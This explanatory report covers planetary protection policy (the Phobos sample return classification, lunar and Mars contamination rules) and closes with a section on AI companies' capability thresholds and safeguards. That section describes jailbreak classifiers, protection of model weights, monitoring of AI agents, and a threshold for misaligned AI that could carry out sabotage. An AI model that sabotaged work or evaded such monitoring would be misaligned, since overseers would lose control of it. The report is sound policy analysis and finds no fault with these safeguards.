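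The committee did not calculate its own probability. Citing the Japanese results, it was confident that samples from 2 to 10 centimetres down would be within the established limits even without the effect of drying, but this was not among the three grounds for its recommendation. One ground was that the two studies, despite their gaps, were "convincing in showing that there is significant sterilization" along the way. The committee also recommended that planetary protection specialists develop a formal method for tracking how uncertainties build up when one model feeds into another. It judged an undiscovered young crater highly unlikely because a published search appeared to have found every large crater less than 20 million years old. This judgement is reasonable, but the committee did not show that it reached SterLim's 99.9999%.

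### The comparison with meteorites

The committee's third ground was that Martian rock reaches Earth naturally. The committee itself estimated that the Zunil impact ejected 20 billion kilograms of rock from Mars and that about 0.5% of this, or 100 million kilograms, reached Earth within a million years. By comparison, a 100-gram Phobos sample would contain 10 milligrams of Martian material.

| | Phobos sample | Meteorites from Zunil |
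|---|---|---|
| Martian rock reaching Earth | 0.00001 kg | 100,000,000 kg |
| Microbes surviving impact on Phobos, or entry and landing on Earth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Microbes surviving radiation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Combined survival | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The meteorites have 10<sup>13</sup> times the mass of the sample and 10<sup>5</sup> times the survival rate, so they would have delivered about 10<sup>18</sup> living microbes for each one in the sample. The fraction of microbes that survive radiation is relatively high for meteorites because some rocks reached Earth soon after the impact, before radiation could sterilise them.

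Those early arrivals landed about a million years ago, so they are weak evidence of the effect on today's biosphere. The committee therefore made a second comparison using only recent meteorites, in which 1 microbe in 100 million would have survived the radiation. It concluded that in the past 50 years alone, meteorites from Zunil had delivered a billion times as many living microbes as the sample would.

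That figure looks too high. The committee appears to have counted a million years' worth of meteorites as the total for 50,000 years. At its own rate of about 100 kilograms a year, the ratio for the past 50 years is closer to 50 million. If microbes survive landing on Phobos as well as SterLim estimated, the ratio falls to about 50,000. The conclusion holds in either case.

On this basis, the committee recommended unrestricted return for samples from both moons. JAXA's team had calculated that Phobos has more Martian material but that more microbes might survive on Deimos, where the rocks land more slowly. The SterLim team thought Deimos was safer. Because survival on impact was uncertain, the committee advised treating the moons alike. It also saw no reason for different rules at depths of 0 to 2 and 2 to 10 centimetres, since penetrating radiation is about equally strong at both. The recommendation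 covers depths only down to 10 centimetres, so a mission that drilled a metre down would need a new assessment.

### Which test decided the matter

The probability limit shaped the studies but did not settle the classification. One team said it could not tell whether the sample met the limit, and the other recommended restriction. The comparison with meteorites did most to settle the classification because it does not depend on how many microbes live on Mars. If Martian rock holds ten times as many as the teams assumed, the sample and the meteorites both carry ten times as many, and the ratio between them stays the same.

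This is close to the last of the six questions, which asks whether equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally. The committee in effect answered "yes" and supplied numbers. The first five are much less useful here because they concern the history of the body itself. Phobos could pass the question about water because it never had any, but its soil could still contain grains from a wet place on Mars. Anyone who stopped at that "yes" would have overlooked the Martian grains, which were the reason for concern.

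COSPAR normally lets the agencies that fly missions categorise them. But Coustenis and colleagues report that, after several years of involvement, COSPAR itself assigned MMX to Category III for the outbound flight and Category V, unrestricted, for the return. They cite the meteorites and the probability limit, which they say a mission can meet through its choice of samples. It could collect 100 grams from no deeper than 5 centimetres, or less than 30 grams from any depth, and it should avoid recent craters. *Mars* (2021), a review of Mars research, gives a looser depth limit of several tens of centimetres for samples under 100 grams.

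MMX's core tubes are 6 centimetres long, so a full core could go slightly too deep for the first option. The planned total of 10 to 30 grams would roughly fit the second option. Both conditions depend on the same contested survival figures as the rest of the probability calculation, so they are better treated as sensible precautions than as proof that the sample meets the limit.

COSPAR has not turned the decision into a general rule. The tables in its 2026 policy do not list Phobos or Deimos, and small bodies are still assessed with the six questions.

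### The objection that remains

SterLim's recommendation points to the main objection, which is that JAXA was supposed to show that its sample met an absolute limit, but the committee relied largely on a relative comparison that the sample was almost certain to pass. JAXA's own team could not say whether the sample met the limit, and the committee was confident but offered no calculation of its own. COSPAR also does not accept the meteorite argument for samples from Mars itself, so accepting it for Martian grains from Phobos may seem inconsistent.

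The reply is that the limit exists to keep the added risk to Earth negligible. If nature delivers the same kind of material in far larger amounts, one more sample adds almost no risk, whatever the absolute probability. The argument is stronger for Phobos than for Mars. Impacts blasted the Martian grains on Phobos off the planet, as they did the Martian meteorites, and the grains have since been exposed to radiation for a long time. Samples that a rover collects on Mars have undergone neither the impact nor the long exposure, and scientists choose the collection sites because they might preserve life. The National Academies therefore stated that their recommendation does not apply to samples from Mars.

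Phobos grains are not a perfect match for Martian meteorites. Rock must leave Mars at about 3.8 kilometres per second to reach Phobos and at more than 5 to escape Mars, so some of the material on Phobos may have been launched more gently than any meteorite. The committee replied that some Martian meteorites show only weak signs of shock, so a gentle enough launch towards Earth is also possible. This does not prove that every type of rock on Phobos also reaches Earth, but the margins are so large that only an extreme difference could change the result.

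### MMX in flight

MMX launched from Tanegashima on 19 October 2026 (20 October in Japan). Smith (2026) reported in *JAXA’s MMX Enroute to Mars To Return Samples of Phobos* that it should reach Mars in August 2027 and land on Phobos no earlier than December 2028. ESA's *Mars moon lander set to launch on 19 October* (2026) puts the landing in 2030. The capsule should come down in Australia in 2031 with at least 10 grams of soil.

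The classification could in principle change before then. Evidence that the sample contained a kind of Martian material that never reaches Earth would challenge the meteorite comparison more seriously than finding life on Mars. Finding life would not be enough to undermine the comparison, because it would imply more microbes in the meteorites too.

The 2026 policy does not apply to missions already in advanced development, so MMX comes under an earlier edition. However, the rule on abandoning samples is older than both the 2026 text and the launch. If the return became restricted, JAXA could probably not assure its safety, because it did not design MMX for containment. Under that rule, the sample should then not come back to the Earth or the Moon, so controllers would have to keep the capsule attached and steer the spacecraft past Earth.

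## 2018 to 2026: pressure to relax the rules for the Moon and Mars

JAXA needed a less restrictive category for its return flight from Phobos. In the same years, companies and some scientists pressed for looser controls on outbound missions, especially landers going to the Moon and Mars.

The scientific argument for relaxing the rules came before the commercial one. In 2013 the astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in the journal Nature Geoscience that the rules over-protected Mars. Impacts on Earth throw rock into space, as impacts on Mars do, so Earth microbes have probably reached Mars already. Any that can live there would be there now, and a spacecraft would add only a few more that either match them or die. On this view, the money spent cleaning landers could pay for missions to look for life.

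Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and her predecessor, John Rummel, defended the controls in the same journal. The dilemma overlooks the possibility that rocks from Earth rarely carried microbes to Mars, or missed the few places where microbes could grow. Rock has to leave Earth at more than twice the speed it needs to leave Mars, and through a much thicker atmosphere. A lander's microbes can also spoil an experiment without growing, because an instrument may detect a dormant cell from the cleanroom.

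### The Stern review

In 2019 NASA's science directorate set up an independent review board under Alan Stern, the planetary scientist who leads the New Horizons mission to Pluto. The board worked from July to September, and NASA released its report on 18 October. Stern's *NASA Planetary Protection Independent Review Board (PPIRB) & Report* describes the report as a "non-consensus" document, so its recommendations did not need every member's agreement.

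Four of the 11 members came from industry, including Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines*. Companies wanted to extract resources from the Moon, Mars and asteroids without rules they considered unnecessary.

The board asked NASA to study how much of the Moon could move from Category II to Category I. It argued that most of the Moon, apart from the ice near the poles, fits the definition of Category I because it has no bearing on how life began. It also asked how much of Mars could move from Category IV to Category II, citing studies suggesting that Earth organisms are unlikely to survive and multiply on the Martian surface. The change would matter far more on Mars than on the Moon, because moving to Category II would remove the spore limit on landers.

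Two other proposals became influential. The board called exclusive reliance on spore counts "an outdated legacy of the 1970s Viking era" and wanted NASA to make more use of genetic methods and of models that estimate the probability of harmful contamination. It also suggested dividing Mars into zones, some reserved for the search for life and others where NASA would accept the much greater contamination that astronauts bring. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) reproduces all of these recommendations.

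### The National Academies' assessment

The Academies' committee agreed with much of the review, including its preference for rules that state an aim and let engineers choose the method. It also noted that the board gave no supporting information for many of its conclusions, which made them hard to evaluate.

It objected to categorising parts of a planet. Planetary protection categorises missions. A weather station and a drill used to search for buried ice could land at the same Martian site and present very different risks, but a map dividing the ground into Category II and Category IV would treat them alike.

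On Mars, the National Academies found the board's evidence "interesting, albeit inconclusive". Mars has at least 44 distinct geological units, ice at many latitudes, possible aquifers and unexplained releases of methane, so results from one dry plain may not apply elsewhere. The committee wanted answers to four questions before anyone relaxed the rules:

- How far would leaks from a human base travel in the thin air, and would they still contain living microbes on arrival?
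- What would happen if a habitat burst?
- Could any Earth microbe survive the radiation and the dry, oxidising surface?
- Could modern genetic methods make some of the controls unnecessary?

Earlier planning documents from NASA and COSPAR had recommended this research, but nobody had funded it.

The committee was more willing to move lunar landers to Category I, although it rejected the claim that most of the Moon is irrelevant to life. The lunar surface preserves a 4-billion-year record of impacts, largely lost on Earth, that is relevant to when life could have begun here.

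It also doubted that Category II's short documents and organic inventory were much of a burden. For the 13 small satellites due to fly on Artemis I, NASA wanted the inventory accurate to 10 grams and had produced a one-page form. Even a student team would already have most of the information in its equipment list.

The difficulties arose with the smallest and largest missions. A small team might not be able to afford the trajectory analysis needed to show that its satellite would not hit Mars by accident. At a lunar base with people and mining machinery, nobody could realistically list every organic material. The committee could not establish whether planetary protection imposes a minimum cost on even the simplest spacecraft, and it asked NASA to find out.

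The review had also suggested that mechanisms other than COSPAR's policy might be "more appropriate" for complying with the Outer Space Treaty. Stern told the committee that the board meant the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The Academies saw no reason to switch, partly because in 2017 that UN committee had named COSPAR as the right body.

### How the Moon's classes changed

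The Moon was in Category I until 2008, when COSPAR moved lunar missions up to Category II because they might disturb deposits of ice and other volatile materials near the poles, according to a NASA slide presentation. All lunar missions then had to meet the Category II rules, even those landing far from any ice.

In July 2020 NASA issued two interim directives, one for the Moon and one for crewed missions to Mars. NASA said the lunar directive covered every mission it was affiliated with. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Issues Interim Modernized Planetary Protection Guidelines* reported that the directive returned most of the Moon's surface to Category I and kept Category II for places such as the permanently shadowed craters. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's head, said in a speech that the aim was to protect "very important scientific sites", as quoted in Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon,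 Mars from contamination* (2020). NASA did not change the rules for robotic missions to Mars.

COSPAR also distinguished between lunar sites but kept every mission in Category II. It consulted interested parties and considered advice from ESA's planetary protection group, NASA's lunar scientists and a National Academies committee, according to SpaceDaily's *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*. The Panel made its recommendation on 18 May 2021, and the Bureau approved the new policy on 3 June.

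Under that policy, flybys and orbiters stay in plain Category II and need no organic inventory. Category IIa covers landers that avoid the poles and the permanently shadowed regions. Their teams list only the organic products that the propulsion system may release, according to the COSPAR notice republished by ISPRS (2021). Category IIb covers landers that enter a permanently shadowed region or the polar areas, in particular those south of 79°S or north of 86°N, and requires a full organic inventory.

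| Rules | Landing on ordinary ground | Landing in a permanently shadowed crater |
|---|---|---|
| COSPAR before 2008 | I | I |
| COSPAR from 2008 | II | II |
| NASA's 2020 directive | I | II |
| COSPAR since 2021 | IIa | IIb |

The two organisations therefore agreed about which places were sensitive but disagreed about the rest of the Moon. Under NASA's directive, a lander on an ordinary plain needed no planetary protection documents. COSPAR wanted at least a record of its exhaust, since the gases can end up in the shadowed craters. Keeping this record takes little effort, and scientists cannot reconstruct it later.

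NASA's separate classes lasted about 14 months, until *NPR 8715.24* took effect in September 2021 and cancelled the lunar directive. COSPAR's version is stricter but still mild. According to the COSPAR panel's website, "no technical planetary protection constraints" apply to one-way lunar missions or to missions returning lunar samples.

### Tardigrades on a private lander

Documentation requirements work only if people report honestly what they are sending. Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon in April 2019 with a payload containing tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years in a dried state, and other biological samples. The payload's owner had not declared them.

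Several organisations could have asked what was in the payload. SpaceIL built the spacecraft, SpaceX launched it, and NASA supplied an instrument and helped with tracking and communications. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews payloads before it licenses a launch, consulted NASA about planetary protection. According to the National Academies, SpaceIL, SpaceX and NASA were all unaware of the payload's contents.

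The Stern board thought the authorities would probably have allowed the tardigrades if the owner had declared them, since Category II does not forbid organisms. It said launch companies cannot realistically verify the biological contents of every payload, especially if someone falsifies the documents. It therefore wanted sanctions against violators rather than more inspections for everyone else.

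The Academies saw a gap in the legal basis for sanctions. NASA can write planetary protection into its contracts, but it is not a regulator. In 2018 the Academies had already called on the US government to decide which agency oversees private missions that do not involve NASA.

The inventory rule might not have caught the tardigrades either, because they weigh far less than the 1-kilogram threshold. The consequences on the Moon were slight because nothing from Earth can multiply there, but they could be serious on Mars. Technicians swab a lander's accessible surfaces, so they could miss a culture of microbes sealed inside a customer's box.

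### Three moves on Mars in 2026

The proposal for probability models made little progress until NASA began seriously planning to send crews to Mars. *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026), presented at a COSPAR meeting in Athens that January, said the existing technical requirements were "not sufficient" for crewed missions, missions that use Martian resources, or robotic spacecraft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface.

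Benardini and colleagues used a rover's wiring as an example. The aim of avoiding harmful contamination becomes a limit of 500,000 spores, and meeting that limit may mean baking the wiring at 150 °C for 25 hours. Nobody can treat an inhabited spacecraft that way. For crewed missions, they could state only the aim and left the limits and methods "TBD".

On 28 August NASA announced a "tiger team", a temporary group of specialists, named Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE). The team was to update the probabilities that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars, according to the call for members that Cowing (2026) republished in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*. It was to focus on Category III orbiters and Category IVa landers, work from September to November, and write a report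 for publication.

Isaacman's directive appeared on 29 September, 18 days after applications for the team closed. It set the limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission as an immediate baseline, so NASA chose the number before the team could report on what goes into the calculation. The limit applies to the chance of exposing another world to Earth life "that could survive and proliferate". Missions searching for life in target regions keep their existing requirements. Read literally, the directive would apply the new limit to a mission that drills for ice to make fuel, even if the ice lies in a special region.

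The new limit applies to a different event from COSPAR's original limit, although Isaacman calls it a return to that limit. The 1964 resolution allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a lander carried even one living organism. A lander with 300,000 spores would exceed that limit but could meet the new one if its microbes were unlikely to escape and grow. The new limit is closer to the allowance NASA gave each Viking launch. It is ten times looser than an equal share of COSPAR's 1969 allowance for the whole planet.

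The directive is also unclear about whether the limit should become stricter or looser. Isaacman wants to "further reduce this threshold", which literally means making the rule stricter, but his stated purpose is to explore faster.

COSPAR's Panel endorsed its own revision of the Mars rules on the same day. Its notice, reprinted in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026), describes a year-long consultation, so the revision was not a response to the directive. Under the revision, mission teams could either use modelling to show that the probability of a contamination event is at most 1 in 10,000 during the 50-year period of biological exploration, or follow the existing prescriptive rules.

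The two documents therefore use the same number but differ in scope. COSPAR would add a route and keep the 50-year period. Isaacman presents probability as the new baseline and says the "original" 50-year period is coming to an end, which would be true if it were counted from Viking.

Panel members had questioned the period too, but their evidence weakens the case for ending it now. Doran and Olson-Francis, in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, noted that planners first set it to cover 100 missions. More than 60 missions have tried to reach Mars, about 24 have succeeded, and only ten have made soft landings. If the period exists to allow a certain amount of research, most of that research has not happened. Isaacman's argument is stronger if the period should end when astronauts arrive, because nobody can keep the area around a crew clean.

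None of this was final in early December 2026. The COSPAR Bureau had not announced a decision on the Mars revision. M-FORCE, which NASA had by then renamed the Microbial Forward Contamination Evaluation team, met in Cleveland in October with eight outside specialists, including a space lawyer and several microbiologists. NASA does not appear to have published the team's findings, and it had not released the recommendations that Isaacman wanted by December.

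### How a calculation changes a category

The proposed Mars route would keep the existing categories. A lander with no life-detection instruments would still be in Category IVa, but its team could argue for different controls instead of meeting the spore limits. Mars orbiter teams already have a similar choice between cleaning the spacecraft and showing that it is unlikely to crash.

Suppose a cargo lander has 5,000 square metres of surface with 300 spores on each, or 1.5 million in all. Under the existing rules, its team would have to get that down to 300,000, an average of 60 per square metre. Under the new route, it could try to show that few of the spores would ever matter. If 1 in 100 leaves the lander, 1 in 1,000 of those survives the sunlight, and 1 in a million of the survivors reaches a place where it can multiply, the result is:

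1,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000015, or about 1 in 67,000

The lander passes without extra cleaning, but the three fractions are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the chance of reaching a suitable place is ten times higher, the result is about 1 in 6,700 and the lander fails. It also fails if there are 100 microbes on board for every spore the standard test detects, which is possible given how many the test can miss.

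Supporters of the route say it directs effort to where it reduces risk. A spore limit does not account for a design that keeps microbes sealed inside, or for a cold, dry landing site. It also cannot accommodate astronauts. Spry et al. (2024), in *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars*, concluded from a series of workshops that protecting Mars during a crewed mission is feasible, but only with agreed figures for how microbes escape, travel and survive, and a risk-based method that agencies and companies accept.

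COSPAR's 2024 rewrite had already moved in this direction, as NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024) noted.

### The worry about the inputs

COSPAR moved away from this kind of calculation in 1984 partly because nobody knew the probability that microbes would grow on Mars. Scientists now know much more about Mars, but they are still revising their estimates of what Earth life can tolerate.

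Doran and Olson-Francis traced the history of the limits that define a special region. In 2006 a group of Mars scientists set the lower temperature limit for growth at −20 °C, including a safety margin. By 2015 the limit was −28 °C. The water activity limit has stayed at 0.5, and the lowest recorded water activity for growth is 0.585. In 2026 Raghavendra and colleagues reported that microbes in imitation Martian soil appeared to accumulate DNA at a water activity of 0.34 or lower.

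That result does not prove that the microbes were multiplying, and Raghavendra's team pointed out that enough warmth and enough water never occur together on Mars today. But if other laboratories confirmed the result, a model that assumed no growth below 0.5 would need revising. A lander that had passed under the old model might then fail under the revised one, possibly after it had already reached Mars.

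A spore count is a crude measure, but an inspector can repeat it before launch. No one can check a probability of 1 in 10,000 against experience, because even a badly wrong estimate would probably produce no visible contamination in the next few dozen missions. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, similarly says that the value of a model that produces such estimates depends on its assumptions and on how people test them.

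Before 1984 each project negotiated its own input values, which encouraged optimistic estimates. For icy moons, Benardini and colleagues divide the work between engineers, who estimate the risks they control, such as a failed engine or a contaminated part, and NASA's scientists, who supply the values for what happens after microbes reach the surface. The same division for Mars would keep teams from picking convenient numbers, and M-FORCE's ranges could be a first set of common values. It would not help with a private mission whose government has no comparable scientists or does not ask for the calculation.

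The 2026 study of spores around a lander shows what better inputs might look like. Its abstract, reprinted in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026), describes a model in which the landing throws 100 living spores 100 metres into the air. The model then gives the probability that a later sample of about 2 square centimetres contains one of them:

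| Wind | Where the rover takes the sample | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 metres | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 20 metres downwind | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 500 metres downwind | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 metres per second | 7 kilometres downwind | About 1 in a billion |

A rover that drives at right angles to the wind should encounter no spores unless vibration from its arm shakes more loose. Sunlight on Mars kills exposed microbes, so the model overstates the risk by assuming that every spore stays alive until the rover collects it.

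The assumption that the landing releases 100 spores matters more. A Category IVa lander may carry far more than 10,000 spores. If the landing released 10,000, each probability would be up to 100 times higher, and a sample taken beside the lander in still air could have about a 1 in 10 chance of containing a spore. The study also covers only a single release, at landing, and only the risk that spores would mislead a search for life. It supports sampling well away from the landing site but does not show what would happen if microbes reached wet ground or leaked from a base for years.

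### What the controls cost

Much of the pressure for change comes from the belief that planetary protection is expensive. ESA tested this belief against its missions since 1985, and *Testing The Hypothesis, 'Planetary Protection Is Expensive' From The ESA Perspective* (Cowing, 2026) reports the findings. Category I and II missions needed no extra staff or investment. Planetary protection cost less than 1% of the mission total for Category III orbiters and up to about 5% for Mars landers. ESA gave no separate figure for restricted return, because safety affects the whole mission.

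According to Blizovsky, the figures are under 1% for the Trace Gas Orbiter and up to about 5% for the lander carrying the Rosalind Franklin rover. They include staff, investment, design, operations and consumables. Rosalind Franklin is meant to search for signs of life, so it needs cleaner hardware than an ordinary lander. Isaacman's directive keeps the existing requirements for such missions, so the savings on ordinary NASA landers could well be smaller than 5%.

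These figures weaken the claim that cleaning has made robotic missions unaffordable. They may not apply to everyone, since ESA's missions are large and its staff have decades of practice. Percentages also leave out delays, and the Stern board complained partly that NASA had added requirements late, when changes cost the most. No comparable figure exists for a crewed Mars lander, because no agency has yet worked out which controls it would have to meet.

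## AI safety levels, 2023 to 2026: tiers for what a model can do

The argument over Mars landers is partly about whether to limit something engineers can count, such as spores, or to estimate how likely harm is. Rules for AI models divide in much the same way. Some laws are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while AI companies' own schemes are based on what the finished model can do, which is closer to the danger but much harder to measure.

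Anthropic published the first of these schemes, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels, as *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025) notes. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

### From an ability to a safeguard

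In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might provide some information about weapons but little beyond what a search engine could find. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could do some work on their own. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above for later.

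A *capability threshold* is a defined ability, such as being able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training in making a biological weapon. The developer has to strengthen its safeguards once a model has that ability, or once tests can no longer rule it out.

One way to test for such an ability is to compare people with and without the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of novices who simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

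Crossing a threshold requires two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures stop customers from misusing the model. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described its plans for both at ASL-3. Smaller AI models called classifiers would screen questions and answers in real time, and others would check conversations afterwards for misuse. Anthropic would quickly fix any *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and fake weights would bait intruders.

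By then the levels had come to name sets of safeguards, while the thresholds described what models could do. In biosafety, a laboratory's level is similarly distinct from a microbe's risk group. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The testing was harder than Anthropic had expected. In a review of its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best one. Without these, a model can look less capable than it is. The first policy had called for a safety margin wide enough that a model that passed would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase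 in scale. Anthropic found that it could not predict capabilities well enough to be confident of that margin. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months.

### What remains of the levels

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current one on 2 December. In that version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), four thresholds take the place of the ladder of levels:

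| Threshold | What AI could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon and use it | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need for a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers |
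| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and scan all critical AI development, test the models' alignment and run ambitious security projects |

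*Misaligned* here means pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as the name of a particular package of safeguards, which it promises not to weaken. There is no ASL-4 package. For the more dangerous abilities, Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and it acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as one.

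The rewrite also weakened the commitment. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans in the table regardless of what its competitors do. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which include protecting weights against even well-resourced thieves, are separate, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

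Anthropic still makes one firm promise to delay development and release. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

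GovAI concluded that honesty about these constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. That is reasonable, but it makes safeguards harder for outsiders to assess. Under the old policy, anyone who knew which threshold a model had crossed could look up the safeguards it needed. Now they have to judge an argument, often without seeing all the evidence.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

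OpenAI tracks models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework uses two tiers, explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critique also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities.

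Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added a level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In April 2026 the company introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, to spot less extreme risks earlier.

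Google DeepMind conducts a *safety case review* before it launches a model that has reached a relevant critical level. The review is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The company also conducts one for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

| Company | Development and internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
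| Anthropic | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research | Publishes an analysis of any significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Needs adequate safeguards during development for Critical models | Needs adequate safeguards before releasing High models |
| Google DeepMind | Reviews the safety case for large-scale use of models at its critical levels for AI research | Reviews the safety case once a model reaches a relevant critical level |

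None of the three companies' schemes requires permission from an outside body. Each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a tier and whether its safeguards are good enough.

### How companies classified particular models

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed it, but it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to draw up plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

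In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. This was a different burden of proof from the one it had used for Opus 4, when doubt was enough to trigger the stronger safeguards. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

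In August 2026, OpenAI treated doubt about a model's capability as decisive. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that tier if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol one tier lower, at High.

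OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), including during training. These steps partly answered the complaint that the company had not worked out a response to the Critical level.

OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had classified as Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Critical is the highest tier, and the rating led OpenAI to restrict the model's release rather than withhold it. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*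 (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release version to defensive security work and planned to open more advanced functions in stages to organisations that protect computer systems.

In November OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, listed tests for the High and Critical tiers in biology, the Critical tier in cybersecurity and the High tier in self-improvement. This suggests that OpenAI still considered it an open question whether the model had reached High, the lower tier, in self-improvement.

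*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic declared that same month that it had met its own research threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told US securities regulators in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its current models.

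The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling of progress that it expects as well as one it observes. Acting early makes sense, since faster research shows up in test scores only after it has happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not identified the future models or said how much acceleration it expects from them.

The consequences of the November declaration are also unclear, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating them. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. If no existing model has crossed it, the declaration may not trigger a review.

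### Tests that no longer set a ceiling

Companies often justify releasing a model by showing that its abilities stay below some level. This works while the model fails the tests. Once it passes nearly all of them, its score shows only the minimum it can do, and nobody can tell how much more it is capable of. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that developers are approaching this point and should plan for it.

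The evidence supports that worry for AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic's best tests based on research tasks had saturated and that the company expressed less confidence in its "low" rating for automated research. Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models succeeded about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

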